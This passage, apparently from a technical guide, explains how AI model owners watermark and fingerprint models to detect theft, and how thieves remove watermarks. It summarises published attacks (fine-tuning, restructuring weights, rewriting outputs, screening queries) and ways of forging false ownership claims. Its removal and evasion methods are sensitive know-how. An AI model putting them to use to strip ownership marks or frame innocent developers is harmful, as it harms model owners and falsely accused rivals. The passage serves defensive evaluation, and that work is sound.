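The inherited signal is probably weaker. An owner who trains the pattern into its own model can use the full probability of every token, whereas a thief usually sees only the chosen words and may mix them with other data. Suppose 65% of the tokens in the original answers are green, and 55% of the student's are (both figures are invented). Reaching z = 5 takes about 280 tokens from the original model but 2,500 from the student. The owner can easily collect that much text from a public service. But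 an honest developer's model might pick up a faint version of the pattern from web pages that quote the owner's model, so a weak signal doesn't prove that the developer deliberately distilled the owner's model.

The other two kinds of watermark carry over to a substitute model less reliably. The substitute has new weights, so a message stored in the original's weights is lost, and the thief is unlikely to send the secret inputs by accident. When Lukas and colleagues trained new image classifiers on a marked model's answers, most of the watermarks disappeared. One that survived on both of their datasets, CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet, makes the network represent secret and ordinary pictures in similar ways, so a copy tends to learn both. But it failed when the thief started from a network already trained on other pictures, as a thief today normally would.

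Another scheme, DAWN, turns a thief's queries into secret inputs. The service gives wrong answers to a small share of queries and records them. If the leaf company falsified one diagnosis in 200, the two-person firm would get about 40 wrong labels for its 8,000 photographs, and its substitute might learn them. Honest farmers would get wrong diagnoses at the same rate. Lukas and colleagues designed an attack for this scheme that removed the watermark on both datasets, so the leaf company would harm its customers for weak protection.

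A thief with no suitable pictures did worse. When Lukas and colleagues trained substitutes on pictures from an unrelated collection, almost all the watermarks survived on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet the substitute wasn't accurate enough to be useful.

### What happened to image watermarks under attack

Researchers who proposed watermarks for image classifiers usually tested them against a few attacks and reported that the watermarks survived. Lee and colleagues examined eleven schemes based on secret inputs and found that the original papers for ten of them had tried at most three of six known attacks. Every scheme was weak against at least two of the six. All eleven failed when the attacker also knew which scheme the owner had used, even without knowing the secret inputs.

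Later experiments gave the attacker less data. Chen and colleagues attacked four kinds of secret inputs with a form of fine-tuning that earlier researchers had thought ineffective. They argue that the fine-tuning in earlier tests was too mild to change the weights much. Those milder versions left more than 95% of the secret answers intact. Lu and colleagues later attacked ten schemes with even less data. The table uses the best version of each attack.

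| Test | Attacker's images | Watermarks removed | Accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 20% of the labelled training set, plus unlabelled images from elsewhere | 4 of 4 | 0.2 to 1.2 |
| The same, CIFAR-100 | As above | 4 of 4 | 1.5 to 2.4 |
| The same, CIFAR-10 | Unlabelled images from elsewhere only | 4 of 4 | 0.3 to 3.2 |
| The same, CIFAR-100 | As above | 4 of 4 | 1.5 to 6.6 |
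| Lu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 1,000 labelled images, 2% of the training set | 10 of 10 | 0.7 to 7.9 |
| The same | 2,000 unlabelled images from elsewhere | 9 of 10 | 1.0 to 9.4 |
| The same | None | 5 of 5 tested | 3.3 to 5.5 |

These results are bad for an owner who relies on the thief's shortage of data, because the shortage gave the thief a strong reason to steal the model but did little to stop the removal of its watermark. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, an attacker with a fifth of the training set could reach only 56.7% accuracy by training from scratch, but got at least 71% by stealing the model and removing its watermark.

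Whether a watermark counts as removed also depends on how much accuracy the thief can tolerate losing. Lu and colleagues call an attack successful if the model keeps at least 90% of its original accuracy, although one of the nine successes in their test with images from elsewhere falls just short, at 89.9%. The two-person firm in the leaf example can tolerate a loss of only three points. With 1,000 labelled images, it could remove six of the ten watermarks within that limit. Removing any of the other four would reduce accuracy by more than that, and all four give different secret inputs different answers. Lu and colleagues' data-free attack worked on the five schemes that use a single answer for every secret input, and it wasn't applicable to the others. Separate random answers therefore seem to make a watermark harder to remove, as well as making the false-match calculation valid.

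Yan and colleagues tested nine published schemes that store a watermark in a model's weights. They changed the structure of the marked networks without changing their outputs, and the owner's test then did no better than chance. The attack needed no data, training or knowledge of the watermark. It worked because these schemes rely on a copy keeping its original layout to locate the weights that hold the watermark. The owner could use the original marked model to undo the changes and read the watermark again. An owner who uses this kind of watermark should therefore archive the exact version released to each recipient and use a test that still works when the structure has changed.

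Lukas and colleagues turned the contest between owner and thief into a game, which is a useful model for an owner's own tests. For each watermark, the owner picks settings d and the thief picks an attack and its settings a. The result V(a, d) is the stolen model's accuracy if the attack removes the watermark and costs no more than five points of accuracy. Otherwise V(a, d) is zero. The owner wants the settings that leave the thief's best attack with the lowest result:

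min over d of [max over a of V(a, d)]

A watermark is robust only if the value of the game is zero. Suppose a light setting fails against fine-tuning, while a heavy one survives fine-tuning but fails against retraining on the model's answers. Someone who tests only fine-tuning would call the heavy setting robust, but the value is still above zero because the thief can retrain.

None of the eleven watermarks was robust. Removing a watermark lowered the model's accuracy by less than one percentage point on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the loss was at most two points for ten of the schemes and three for the eleventh. The thief had more data than the one in Lu and colleagues' study. The thief could use a third of the training set to alter a stolen model, and all of the training images, without their original labels, to train a substitute. No single attack removed every watermark from the ImageNet models,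 but a combination of two did, so the thief didn't need to know which watermark the owner had chosen.

These experiments date from 2021 to 2024 and used small image classifiers, so their costs are a poor guide to costs for large chat models. They are better evidence that designers' own tests can miss weaknesses, because watermarks that had passed those tests repeatedly failed when other researchers attacked them.

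### Secret prompts in language models

The same thing happened with language models in September 2025, when Nasery and colleagues attacked ten schemes for identifying them through queries. Eight are watermarks in the sense used here, and the other two are fingerprints. In their tests, the thief has the weights, runs the model as a service and knows how the scheme works, but doesn't know the owner's secret prompts. The attack success rate is the share of those prompts that no longer identify the model.

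Their summary gives attack success rates of 100% for six of the watermarks, 94% for one and 65% for another. Some of these rates assume that the owner accepts only an answer in exactly the right form. A sensible owner would also accept, for example, the secret word later in the answer. The next table shows how the attacks did against more lenient tests, where Nasery and colleagues ran them. Quality in the table is the average score on four benchmarks, relative to the model's score before the attack.

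| Watermark | Secret prompt and expected answer | Prompts that fail | Quality lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | A message to decode; a set solution | 100% | Under 5% |
| Chain & Hash | An uncommon question; a random word | 95% | Under 6% |
| Perinucleus | An ordinary question; an unlikely but sensible word | 100% | Under 5% |
| Implicit Fingerprint | A natural question; a longer, related answer | 100% | Under 10% |
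| FPEdit | A short phrase; another short phrase | About 90% | About 10% |
| EditMF | A question about an invented novel; its invented hero | About 95% on one model, 70% on another | Almost none |
| MergePrint | A meaningless string; a set answer | 100% | None |
| Domain-specific watermark | A question on one subject; text with too many green tokens | 65% | 8% |

The 65% rate applies to each answer, so an owner who asks many questions could still easily detect the copy. For the domain-specific watermark, the test on each answer has a false-match rate of 1%. Over 100 questions, an unrelated model should match about once, while the attacked copy should still match about 35 times. Nasery and colleagues agree that repeated queries would strengthen the evidence, but warn that the thief might work out the watermark's subject and refuse to answer questions about it.

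The same reasoning applies to EditMF. If the owner plants 16 invented novels and 70% of the prompts fail, about five of the invented heroes still appear, and an unrelated model would not be expected to name them. If 95% fail, about one still appears. With Chain & Hash, if 95% of 128 secret prompts fail, about six still match. If an unrelated model had a 0.2% chance of producing each secret word by accident, it would produce six or more matches about three times in 10 million. These owners could still make a good case, but the schemes in the table with a rate of 100% had no matches left.

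The attacks exploited four weaknesses. Many schemes make the model give a fixed answer, which is easy to disrupt, and assign that answer a suspiciously high probability. Some use prompts that no normal customer would write. In others, the secret answers share features that leave traces in the model's replies to ordinary prompts. Nasery and colleagues therefore recommend natural-looking prompts, answers that don't stand out in the model's probabilities, a test that doesn't depend on exact wording, and secret prompt-answer pairs that are independent of one another.

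EditMF and the domain-specific watermark come closest to meeting the third recommendation. EditMF's test uses several wordings of each question and looks only for a name, while the domain-specific test doesn't need any particular word. These two schemes also did best overall, which is some evidence for the recommendation, although two schemes are a small sample. The tested models had roughly 1 to 8 billion weights and worked as ordinary chatbots. Nasery and colleagues didn't test models that reason at length or use tools, and an owner of such a model should repeat the attacks before using these rates to conclude that a watermark would or wouldn't survive.

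### When the thief has another good model

Nasery and colleagues assume that the thief can't run a different language model of the same quality. Otherwise, the thief could have that model rewrite every answer, which would destroy the exact wording. They base this assumption on the incentive argument.

The argument works if the other model is as good as the stolen one, but a weaker model may be enough. The best open-weight models are now only a few months behind the best closed ones, and rewriting an answer is usually easier than producing it. A free model that can't solve a difficult programming problem may still be able to reword the stolen model's explanation of the solution. The thief would then get most of the stolen model's advantage while hiding its choice of words. The owner of a leading chat model should therefore expect the thief to have such a model, which makes the published attack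 rates too favourable to the owner.

Rewriting a million answers of 2,000 tokens would cost less than $10,000, at RAND's 2024 estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief has to keep paying for rewriting as long as the service runs, whereas fine-tuning is a single expense. Rewriting also delays answers, and the weaker model may introduce mistakes, especially in code or mathematics, where a small change can make a correct answer wrong.

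Some watermarks should survive rewriting better than others. A pattern of green tokens depends on word order, so a thorough rewrite would probably erase most of it. An invented hero's name may well survive, because a faithful rewrite has to keep the facts. The owner can test this cheaply by passing the marked model's answers through the best free model and counting the remaining matches.

The assumption that the thief has no second classifier is often more realistic for a specialised model. If no free model can identify grapevine diseases, the two-person firm has no other model to check or replace the leaf company's diagnoses. But the thief in Lu and colleagues' study had no second classifier either, and still removed watermarks with a few thousand images or none.

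### Stating how strong a watermark is

"Robust" means little unless the owner says what it costs to remove the watermark and what else the thief could do with the money. Using the terms of the earlier cost comparison, a simple measure is

strength = R / (the smallest of T, F and D)

R is what it costs a particular attacker to remove the watermark, including the value of any quality the model loses. As before, T is the cost of training a model, F is the cost of paying the owner, and D is the cost of settling for a free model.

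Suppose fine-tuning for $20,000 removes the watermark but lowers the model's quality by two points, each worth $50,000 to the thief. The total cost of removal, R, is then $120,000. In the earlier example, the cheapest alternative was a $600,000 licence, so D is $600,000 and the watermark's strength, R/D, is 20%. Dividing R by the $20m cost of training instead would give only 0.6%. For a thief who can't buy a licence because of sanctions, the cheapest alternative is the free model at $1m, and the strength falls to 12%. If somebody releases a better free model and D drops to $200,000, the strength rises to 60% for both thieves, although the watermark hasn't changed.

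A strength below 100% can be enough to deter a thief, who also has to acquire the weights and may get caught by other means. If the weights cost $50,000 and the thief still has a 2% chance of losing $2m, the expected cost of theft is $90,000 before any removal. The licence becomes the better choice once R passes $510,000, a strength of 85%. At a strength of 20%, the watermark adds to the cost of theft but doesn't prevent it.

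A report of watermark survival should state the attacker's data and budget, the accuracy lost, the detection threshold and its false-match probability, and whether the attacker knew the scheme. Someone other than the watermark's designer should run the attack.

A watermark's measured strength can depend more on the attacker's data than on anything else. In Lukas and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, one attack removed nine of the eleven watermarks with about $10 of computing, compared with $43 for training from scratch. Removal therefore cost 23% as much as training, which is the watermark's strength, but this leaves out the price of the images. If the 1.28 million labelled images needed for training cost five cents each, training from scratch costs about $64,000. The attack needed at least 500,000 suitable unlabelled images. If the thief already has them, the strength falls to 0.02%. If the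 thief has to collect them at a cent each, removal costs about $5,000 and the strength is 8%.

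## Recognising a copy of a model that was never marked

Fingerprints rely on traces of the original training that survive in a copy. They work best against a thief who can do little training, because the changes such a thief can make leave most of the original structure in place. Besides fine-tuning the copy, the thief can prune, quantise or merge it, all of which need little or no training. Pruning deletes weights, individually or in whole rows, columns or layers. Quantising rounds the weights to fewer bits. Merging averages the copy's weights with those of another model that has the same architecture.

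Retraining from random weights would erase the traces, but it costs as much as building the model honestly. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't erase them, even in very large amounts. Llemma, a mathematics model, was made by training Meta's Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5% of the original amount. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, could still detect the relationship between the two models. At the processor speed and prices used earlier, that much extra training would cost about $53,000 to $106,000 for a model with 7 billion weights, compared with $142,000 to $283,000 for training from scratch. If training is the thief's only alternative, the fingerprint's strength against ordinary fine-tuning is therefore above 37%. A thief who trains specifically to remove the fingerprint might pay less.

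### Comparing the weights

Two models with very different weights can compute exactly the same outputs. A thief can renumber the units inside a network, or double some weights and halve others to compensate. Subtracting one model's weights from the other's may therefore miss a copy, so the owner needs to compare quantities that stay the same under such changes.

Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, calculate these quantities from the attention layers, the parts of a language model that control how much each token draws on the others. The model represents each token as a row of numbers. Two weight matrices, W_Q and W_K, transform these rows, and the attention score between tokens x and y is, up to a constant,

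(x · W_Q)(y · W_K)ᵀ = x · (W_Q · W_Kᵀ) · yᵀ

where ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. The score depends only on the product W_Q · W_Kᵀ, so a change to W_Q has no effect if a change to W_K cancels it. Write P for a renumbering and C for a change of this kind. The disguised matrices are P · W_Q · C and P · W_K · (C⁻¹)ᵀ. SELF uses two products:

A = W_Q · W_Kᵀ, which becomes P · A · Pᵀ

B = W_Qᵀ · W_K, which becomes Cᵀ · B · (Cᵀ)⁻¹

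The disguise leaves the singular values of A and the eigenvalues of B unchanged. Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions. Eigenvalues are the factors by which a matrix scales the vectors whose direction it preserves.

In this small example, each bracket is one row of a matrix. The disguise swaps the rows of both weight matrices, doubles the first column of W_Q and halves the first column of W_K.

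| | Original | Disguised copy |
|---|---|---|
| W_Q | (7, 0), (12, 1) | (24, 1), (14, 0) |
| W_K | (1, 0), (0, 2) | (0, 2), (0.5, 0) |
| A | (7, 0), (12, 2) | (2, 12), (0, 7) |
| Singular values of A | 14 and 1 | 14 and 1 |
| B | (7, 24), (0, 2) | (7, 48), (0, 2) |
| Eigenvalues of B | 7 and 2 | 7 and 2 |

The singular values of A are the square roots of the eigenvalues of A · Aᵀ. In the original, A · Aᵀ has the rows (49, 84) and (84, 148). Its eigenvalues solve x² − 197x + 196 = 0, so they are 196 and 1, and the singular values of A are 14 and 1. B has a zero below its diagonal, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries. The two singular values of A and the two eigenvalues of B are still the same after all eight weights have changed.

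SELF then scales each list so that its squares add up to 1, which gives (0.997, 0.071) and (0.962, 0.275) in the example. The distance between two models is the sum of the absolute differences between their lists. It is 0 for the disguised copy and 1.21 for an unrelated model whose two lists are both (0.8, 0.6). For a real model, SELF takes the 256 largest singular values and the 256 largest eigenvalues from each of the first eight layers, or 4,096 numbers in all. SELF counts a distance below 24 as a match.

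| Model compared with Llama 2 7B | Distance |
|---|---|
| Quantised to 4 bits | 0.02 |
| Fine-tuned for chat | 0.8 |
| Pruned to 2.7 billion weights, then trained further | 9.8 |
| Fine-tuned on 500 billion tokens, mostly code | 12.7 |
| Pruned to 1.3 billion weights, with no further training | 23.3 |
| Nearest of ten unrelated models | 34.5 |

Quantising a copy has almost no effect, but heavy pruning brings it within a point of the threshold. A merged Japanese model was only 2.1 to 2.2 from each of its three parents. The method missed one merged model that contained a very small share of TinyLlama, and so did the two rival methods in the same test.

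Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 to change its fingerprint. The distance stayed below 17 even after the model had become useless. This result is encouraging, but it comes from the designers' own test, and such tests proved unreliable for watermarks.

The rival methods HuRef and REEF also look inside the model, but their results depend on the text the examiner feeds it. REEF's similarity scores between Llama 2 7B and seven unrelated models were 0.19 to 0.24 on one set of texts and 0.59 to 0.68 on another. By choosing the input, Zhang and colleagues raised HuRef's similarity score between Llama 2 and the unrelated Qwen1.5 7B from 28% to 95%. A dishonest accuser could not manipulate a fingerprint that uses only the weights in this way, because it requires no input text.

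### Testing for a shared starting point

SELF's threshold of 24 comes from experience with particular models. Zhu and colleagues instead calculate how often two independent models would look as similar as the suspect and the original. They treat two models as independent if their training started from separate sets of random weights.

One test for copying relies on the numbering of a network's hidden units, which are its intermediate values. The numbering is arbitrary before training, and standard training methods treat every unit alike. If two models are independent, unit 17 in the first should therefore resemble unit 17 in the second no more than it resembles any other unit in the second. In a fine-tuned copy, unit 17 still resembles the original's unit 17.

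The owner can compute any measure of similarity, shuffle the units of its own model T times, and recompute the measure after each shuffle. If the original order gives a higher similarity than all the shuffles, the p-value is 1/(T + 1), so 999 shuffles can show significance at one in a thousand. For stronger evidence without so many shuffles, Zhu and colleagues match every unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and check whether the matches are in order:

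r = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (h(h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units and d is the difference between the positions of two matched units. Suppose a layer has five units and the matching pairs them in order but swaps the last two. Then Σd² = 2 and r = 0.9. Of the 120 possible orders, five score at least that high, so the p-value is 5/120, or 4.2%. A real layer has thousands of units, so even a roughly ordered matching is extremely unlikely to arise by chance.

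Zhu and colleagues tested the 210 pairs formed by 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture. All 69 related pairs had extremely small p-values. The p-value calculation is valid whatever data the models used, and it assumes nothing about how the suspect's developer trained the suspect model. It therefore protects an honest developer even when the accuser knows nothing about that training.

A thief can defeat this test by renumbering the hidden units. Zhu and colleagues therefore propose a second test that aligns the units of the two models and then compares them. It also works between different architectures, and it identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had used to build the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. The test's result isn't an exact p-value, although it behaved like one on 141 unrelated pairs. It was almost zero for every related pair they tried, even after they had retrained whole layers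 from scratch.

### Questions that relatives answer alike

A host who offers only an API can prevent all these weight comparisons. The owner then has to find questions that the original and its copies answer the same way, but that unrelated models answer differently.

*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions to test whether a suspect model derives from the owner's. Suppose the owner's model correctly answers B. The owner picks an answer to which the model assigns a low probability, say D, and runs an automatic search for 20 tokens of extra text that make the model answer D. The owner then asks the suspect model the altered question. A derived model often switches to D as well, because it has inherited the original's sensitivity to that text.

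The margin of a question measures how completely the extra text changes the answer. If the model gives D a probability q, its log-odds are L = ln(q / (1 − q)). The margin is

Γ = the smaller of L with the extra text and −L without it

A margin of 3 means that D's probability is at most 4.7% without the text and at least 95.3% with it. Let ε_D be the most that later changes to a copy reduce the log-odds of D, and ε_I the most that the text raises them in an unrelated model, starting from the original's log-odds without the text. With σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), the probability of answering D is

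at least σ(Γ − ε_D) for a copy, and at most σ(ε_I − Γ) for an unrelated model

These limits guarantee a gap if 2Γ exceeds ε_D + ε_I. In Wu and colleagues' measurements, an ε_D of 2.97 and an ε_I of 3.98 covered 90% of cases, so Γ must exceed 3.48. With these values and a margin of 4.5, a copy would answer D at least 82% of the time and an unrelated model at most 37%. But more forceful text also influences unrelated models more, so ε_I can grow with Γ. Wu and colleagues therefore stop the search once a question reaches the required margin.

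The score is the share of questions on which the suspect gives the chosen answer. If copies and unrelated models differ by a gap g in their expected scores, and the threshold is halfway between them, the probability of either kind of error with n independent questions is at most

exp(−n · g² / 2)

Wu and colleagues used 20 questions for each original. The last column below shows how many they would need to lower this bound to 1%, assuming the expected scores equal the average scores.

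| Original | Its own score | Average copy | Average unrelated model | Questions for a 1% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B Instruct | 100% | 68% | 10% | 28 |
| Qwen3 1.7B Base | 90% | 67% | 31% | 72 |
| Mistral 7B | 60% | 43% | 16% | 127 |
| Llama 3 8B | 65% | 45% | 29% | 339 |

Each question takes about 20 minutes of computing to prepare, so 20 questions take less than seven hours and 339 take almost five days, which is a small amount of computing for a company with a valuable model.

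The copies included models fine-tuned for tasks, languages or specialist fields, and others that developers had pruned or merged. Wu and colleagues report their results as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen copy scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated model. Their method averaged 0.99, against 0.91, 0.89 and 0.79 for three earlier query methods (ZeroPrint, ProFLingo and TRAP). But an owner can't tell from AUC which score justifies an accusation.

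In the individual scores for both Qwen models and Llama 3, a threshold of 8 matches in 20 would have caught 32 of 35 copies and flagged none of the unrelated models in 23 comparisons. The threshold would probably do less well on new models, because it was chosen using these same scores. A model choosing among four options at random would also reach it about one time in ten. With 200 questions and the same 40% threshold, the Chernoff bound on that probability is 2 in 100,000. If unrelated models give the matching answer 31% of the time, as Qwen3 Base does, the bound is 2.7%. The owner should therefore measure the rate on unrelated models instead of assuming 25%.

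A copy can also score lower in real use. When Wu and colleagues queried Llama 3 8B Instruct through a commercial service, even the original scored only 29%. This was higher than the scores of three unrelated models (0%, 6% and 12%), but a fixed threshold of 40% would have missed the original.

The merging test was mild because it mixed Qwen3 Base only with its own chat version. The AUC stayed at 1.0 for every mixture, but an owner who expects merging should repeat the test with a less closely related model.

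Quantising affects answers more than it affects weight comparisons. Zhao, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *SIF*, tested query fingerprints on LLaVA-1.5 7B, a model that answers questions about pictures. Their own method, SIF, alters a picture slightly so that the model still describes it sensibly but uses more words from a secret list, much like the green tokens of a text watermark. After 4-bit quantisation, SIF had a match rate of 49%, compared with 31% to 43% for six earlier methods that leave the model unmarked. After full fine-tuning, the rates were 31% to 67% for SIF and 0% to 49% for the earlier methods.

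Such natural-looking questions matter because whoever hosts a copy can block strange ones. Zhao and colleagues showed that screening queries could prevent several existing fingerprints from being detected while wrongly flagging fewer than 5% of ordinary queries. Wu and colleagues' basic questions contain strings of nonsense that a host could detect. Versions that scatter the extra text through the question look more natural, and they still separated copies from unrelated models well.

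The owner also has to keep the questions secret. When Wu and colleagues gave an attacker half of them, the attacker could remove the chosen answers to those by fine-tuning, but some of the other questions still worked. A sensible owner would prepare many questions and use each only once.

### Traces of the training data

The leaf company can't use multiple-choice questions on a classifier, but it has a private collection of 200,000 photographs that a thief probably lacks. *Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) uses the original training data as the fingerprint. Training tends to make a classifier more confident on the examples it was trained on than on new ones, and a copy can inherit some of this difference.

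To measure the suspect model's certainty through an ordinary account, the examiner adds increasing random noise to a photograph until the model's answer changes. The more noise this takes, the further the photograph is from the point at which the model would choose another class. The examiner repeats this with 30 random patterns of noise. A small network, which the owner has trained on the behaviour of the owner's model, combines the results into one score per photograph.

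The last step compares n private photographs with n new ones:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n + s₂²/n)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two average scores and s₁ and s₂ their standard deviations. Suppose the score is the number of steps of noise a photograph withstands. The company's training photographs average 12 steps, new ones average 10, and both standard deviations are 4. With 50 photographs in each group, t = 2.5 and the one-sided p-value is about 0.7%. With ten in each group, t is 1.1 and the p-value about 14%, which is too weak to conclude anything from. A difference this small can't be detected from a single photograph, only from the average over many.

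Maini and colleagues tested six kinds of copy on each of two image collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The copies included a fine-tuned model, a model trained from scratch on the stolen data, and substitutes trained only on the original's answers. With ten private pictures and query access, 10 of the 12 copies had p-values below 5%. The two exceptions were the CIFAR-100 substitutes, which are the closest to what the two-person firm would make. With full access to the suspect model, their p-values fell to around 1%.

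Testing 100 photographs takes almost 30,000 queries. At one cent each, they would cost about $300, but if the rival limits each account to 50 queries a day, the test would take about 600 days from one account. The company also has to show the rival some of its private photographs, so it should choose ones it is willing to reveal.

The result shows at most that the suspect learned from the data, directly or through another model. If the photographs came from a public collection, an honest rival could have trained on them too. The test is much more convincing for photographs that never left the company. The new photographs should also come from the same kinds of farms and cameras as the old ones. Otherwise, one group may simply be easier to classify.

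### How many unrelated models it takes

Owners need to know how often each method would lead them to accuse an honest developer. The fairest comparison tests every method on the same models. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes LeafBench, a benchmark of 149 versions of seven base models, including fine-tuned, merged and distilled ones. Zhang and colleagues used 65 of them, probably because many of the rest differ only in their instructions or other additions that don't change the weights. The first three rows below come from that comparison. The row for Wu and colleagues uses the threshold of 8 matches in 20, and the last row uses ten private pictures and a 5% significance level.

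| Method | Access | Copies recognised | Unrelated controls | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SELF | Weights | 97.9% | Models from the other LeafBench families | 1% |
| HuRef | Weights and chosen inputs | 88.8% | As above | 1% |
| REEF | Weights and chosen inputs | 62.7% | As above | 1% |
| Zhu and colleagues' first test | Weights | 69 of 69 pairs | 141 pairs | Set by the chosen p-value |
| Wu and colleagues | Queries | 32 of 35 | 23 comparisons | 0 |
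| Maini and colleagues | Queries | 10 of 12 | 2 | 0 |

SELF's accuracy on LeafBench was 99.6% at its threshold of 24, but Zhang and colleagues chose that threshold partly because accuracy peaked there. A false-match rate of 1% is also too high for a wide search, because an owner who screened 10,000 honest models would flag 100 of them.

Zero false matches can mean very little when there are few controls. If none of n independent controls matches, the owner can say with 95% confidence only that the true false-match rate is below

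1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For the ten unrelated models that Zhang and colleagues compared with Llama 2, this limit is 26%. Maini and colleagues had only one control for each image collection, which gives a limit of 95%. Showing a rate below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 controls. The controls must also be independent. Several of Wu and colleagues' controls, including Llemma, are related to Llama 2, so the set provides less evidence than its size suggests.

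Zhu and colleagues' first test doesn't need thousands of controls because its p-value follows from the shuffling argument. This makes it the best evidence against a thief who hasn't renumbered anything. If the thief has, the owner must use SELF or the second test, and the false-match rate then depends on controls.

### Relatives that aren't copies

Weight comparisons identify a family of models, and two models in a family can have different owners. Suppose one company fine-tunes the free Qwen2.5 7B for medicine and another fine-tunes it for spreadsheets. Zhang and colleagues measured two such models at distances of 0.7 and 1.3 from their common base, so the distance between them can't be more than 2.0. SELF would classify either one as a copy of the other, although neither company took anything from its rival.

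Zhu and colleagues confirmed that Mistral's leaked Miqu model derives from Meta's Llama 2 70B, so a comparison would link a pirated copy of Miqu to Meta's model as well as to Mistral's. An owner who built on a free model therefore has to show that the suspect model contains the owner's additions. A watermark added during fine-tuning could show this, as could a test that uses only the private fine-tuning data.

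Distillation causes the opposite error, a missed copy, because a student can learn from a model without inheriting any of its weights. FuseLLM 7B started from Llama 2's weights and learned from the outputs of two other models, OpenLLaMA and MPT. Its SELF distance was 0.4 from Llama 2 but 56 and 45 from the other two, well within the range for unrelated models.

Query fingerprints can sometimes detect this kind of copying. Wu and colleagues trained a Llama 2 student on 2,472 of Mistral 7B's answers to multiple-choice questions. The student's AUC for the Mistral fingerprint rose from 0.31 to 0.88, meaning it outscored about seven of the eight unrelated models used as controls. That is grounds for suspicion, but at least one control did about as well. The training questions also had the same format as the fingerprint, so a student trained on ordinary conversations might inherit less of the fingerprint.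 An owner who suspects distillation should run such a test anyway, since a large distance between the weights doesn't rule it out.

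## Turning a match into a claim that others accept

A match may convince the owner who built and ran the test, but a judge, a hosting site or a customer of the accused company has to consider that the owner may have made a mistake or cheated.

### What a third party needs

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, set out what a judge should check when an owner relies on secret inputs. The owner's model must give the chosen answers, and the suspect model must give enough of them. The owner must also have fixed the inputs and answers before the suspect's developer put its own claim on record. A cryptographic commitment can prove this:

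c = H(model, inputs, answers, r)

H is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code, and r is a random number that stops anyone from guessing the contents. The owner publishes c, which reveals nothing about the secret, on a dated public record. In a dispute, the owner gives the judge the original material, and the judge recalculates c. Changing even one answer would produce a different code.

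An owner with 400 secret questions can commit to each one separately. The judge then picks 100 at random, and the owner reveals only those. A thief who trains a copy to stop answering those 100 still doesn't know the other 300.

The judge should also ask how many commitments the owner has made. An owner with 10,000 different answer lists on record could reveal whichever one happened to match. If the false-match bound for one list is 2 in 10 million, the bound on the chance that at least one of the 10,000 falsely matches is 0.2%.

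Both sides also need to know the threshold in advance. Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge train some independent models, make some copies, and measure how often each gives the secret answers. In their test of abstract pictures with random answers on CIFAR-10, the highest independent model scored 10% and the lowest copy 48%. If the threshold were 10%, the judge could convict an honest developer whose model scored slightly higher by chance. If it were 48%, a thief could escape by weakening the watermark a little. They prefer a value in between, which was 29% in this test.

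Comparisons of weights need the same kind of context. In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) describe a tool that reports, with every result, how unrelated models score, and names a parent only if its estimated probability is at least 90%. They consider a false accusation worse than a missed copy. Their test produced no false matches in 107 comparisons, which would put the false-match rate below 2.8% with 95% confidence if the comparisons were independent. But the comparisons involved only 15 suspect models and eight possible parents, so they were not independent, and the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests.

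Comparing weights also requires the suspect's file. Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *iSeal*, warn that a dishonest accuser could use a claim to obtain a competitor's weights. A neutral expert should therefore receive both files and give the parties only the result.

### When the thief claims to be the owner

A thief can add a second watermark to a stolen model and accuse the real owner of theft. The owner can rebut the accusation by producing an original without the thief's watermark. This doesn't work if the thief instead finds inputs for which the stolen model's existing outputs can pass as a watermark, because the original produces the same outputs.

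A dated commitment settles both cases, since the thief can't study the model before getting it. But the owner should register a commitment to every version before anyone outside the company can get that version. If a partner receives an unreleased model in March and registers a commitment to it in April, while the owner waits until the launch in June, the partner has the earlier date.

### Tests that innocent models match

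A registration date doesn't protect against an accuser who designs a dishonest test. Small alterations to a picture can make many models trained for the same task give the same wrong answer. An accuser can prepare such pictures, register them as a watermark, and wait for an innocent competitor to release a model that may give the same wrong answers.

Liu and colleagues tried this against five schemes that count matching answers. On CIFAR-10, an innocent model with a different architecture and different training pictures gave 69% to 94% of the chosen answers. The in-between thresholds were only 29% to 62%, so all five false claims succeeded. Three still succeeded at the strictest thresholds. Amazon's commercial face-analysis service, Rekognition, gave 68% of the chosen answers, which was also above every in-between threshold, although each question had only two possible answers.

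The CIFAR-10 pictures took about 14 minutes to prepare, after three hours of training ten helper models. At the hourly rates used earlier, this computing costs less than $10, excluding the accuser's own model. An accuser whose model had only 75% accuracy could still make a false claim against a model with 86%.

The false-match calculations for watermarks hold only if the owner drew the answers at random, so they don't protect the innocent model. A judge can ensure this randomness by choosing the secret inputs and answers, but for a watermark the judge has to do so before every release. The judge could instead run the accuser's inputs on several independent models and reject the claim if those models match too. Liu and colleagues note that an accuser who files many claims could learn enough about the judge's models to get around them, so they recommend limiting or charging for claims.

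A developer can also train a model to resist altered pictures. In the experiment, this training cut the innocent model's matches from 94.3% to 32.5% but lowered its accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%. A match rate of 32.5% would still have been enough for a false claim at the 29% threshold, so the judge's checks offer better protection.

These experiments used image classifiers. Fingerprints that add optimised text to a question may have the same weakness, since forceful text also influences unrelated language models. An owner who uses such fingerprints should give the judge both the questions and the program that generated them.

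### Imitating another model's fingerprint

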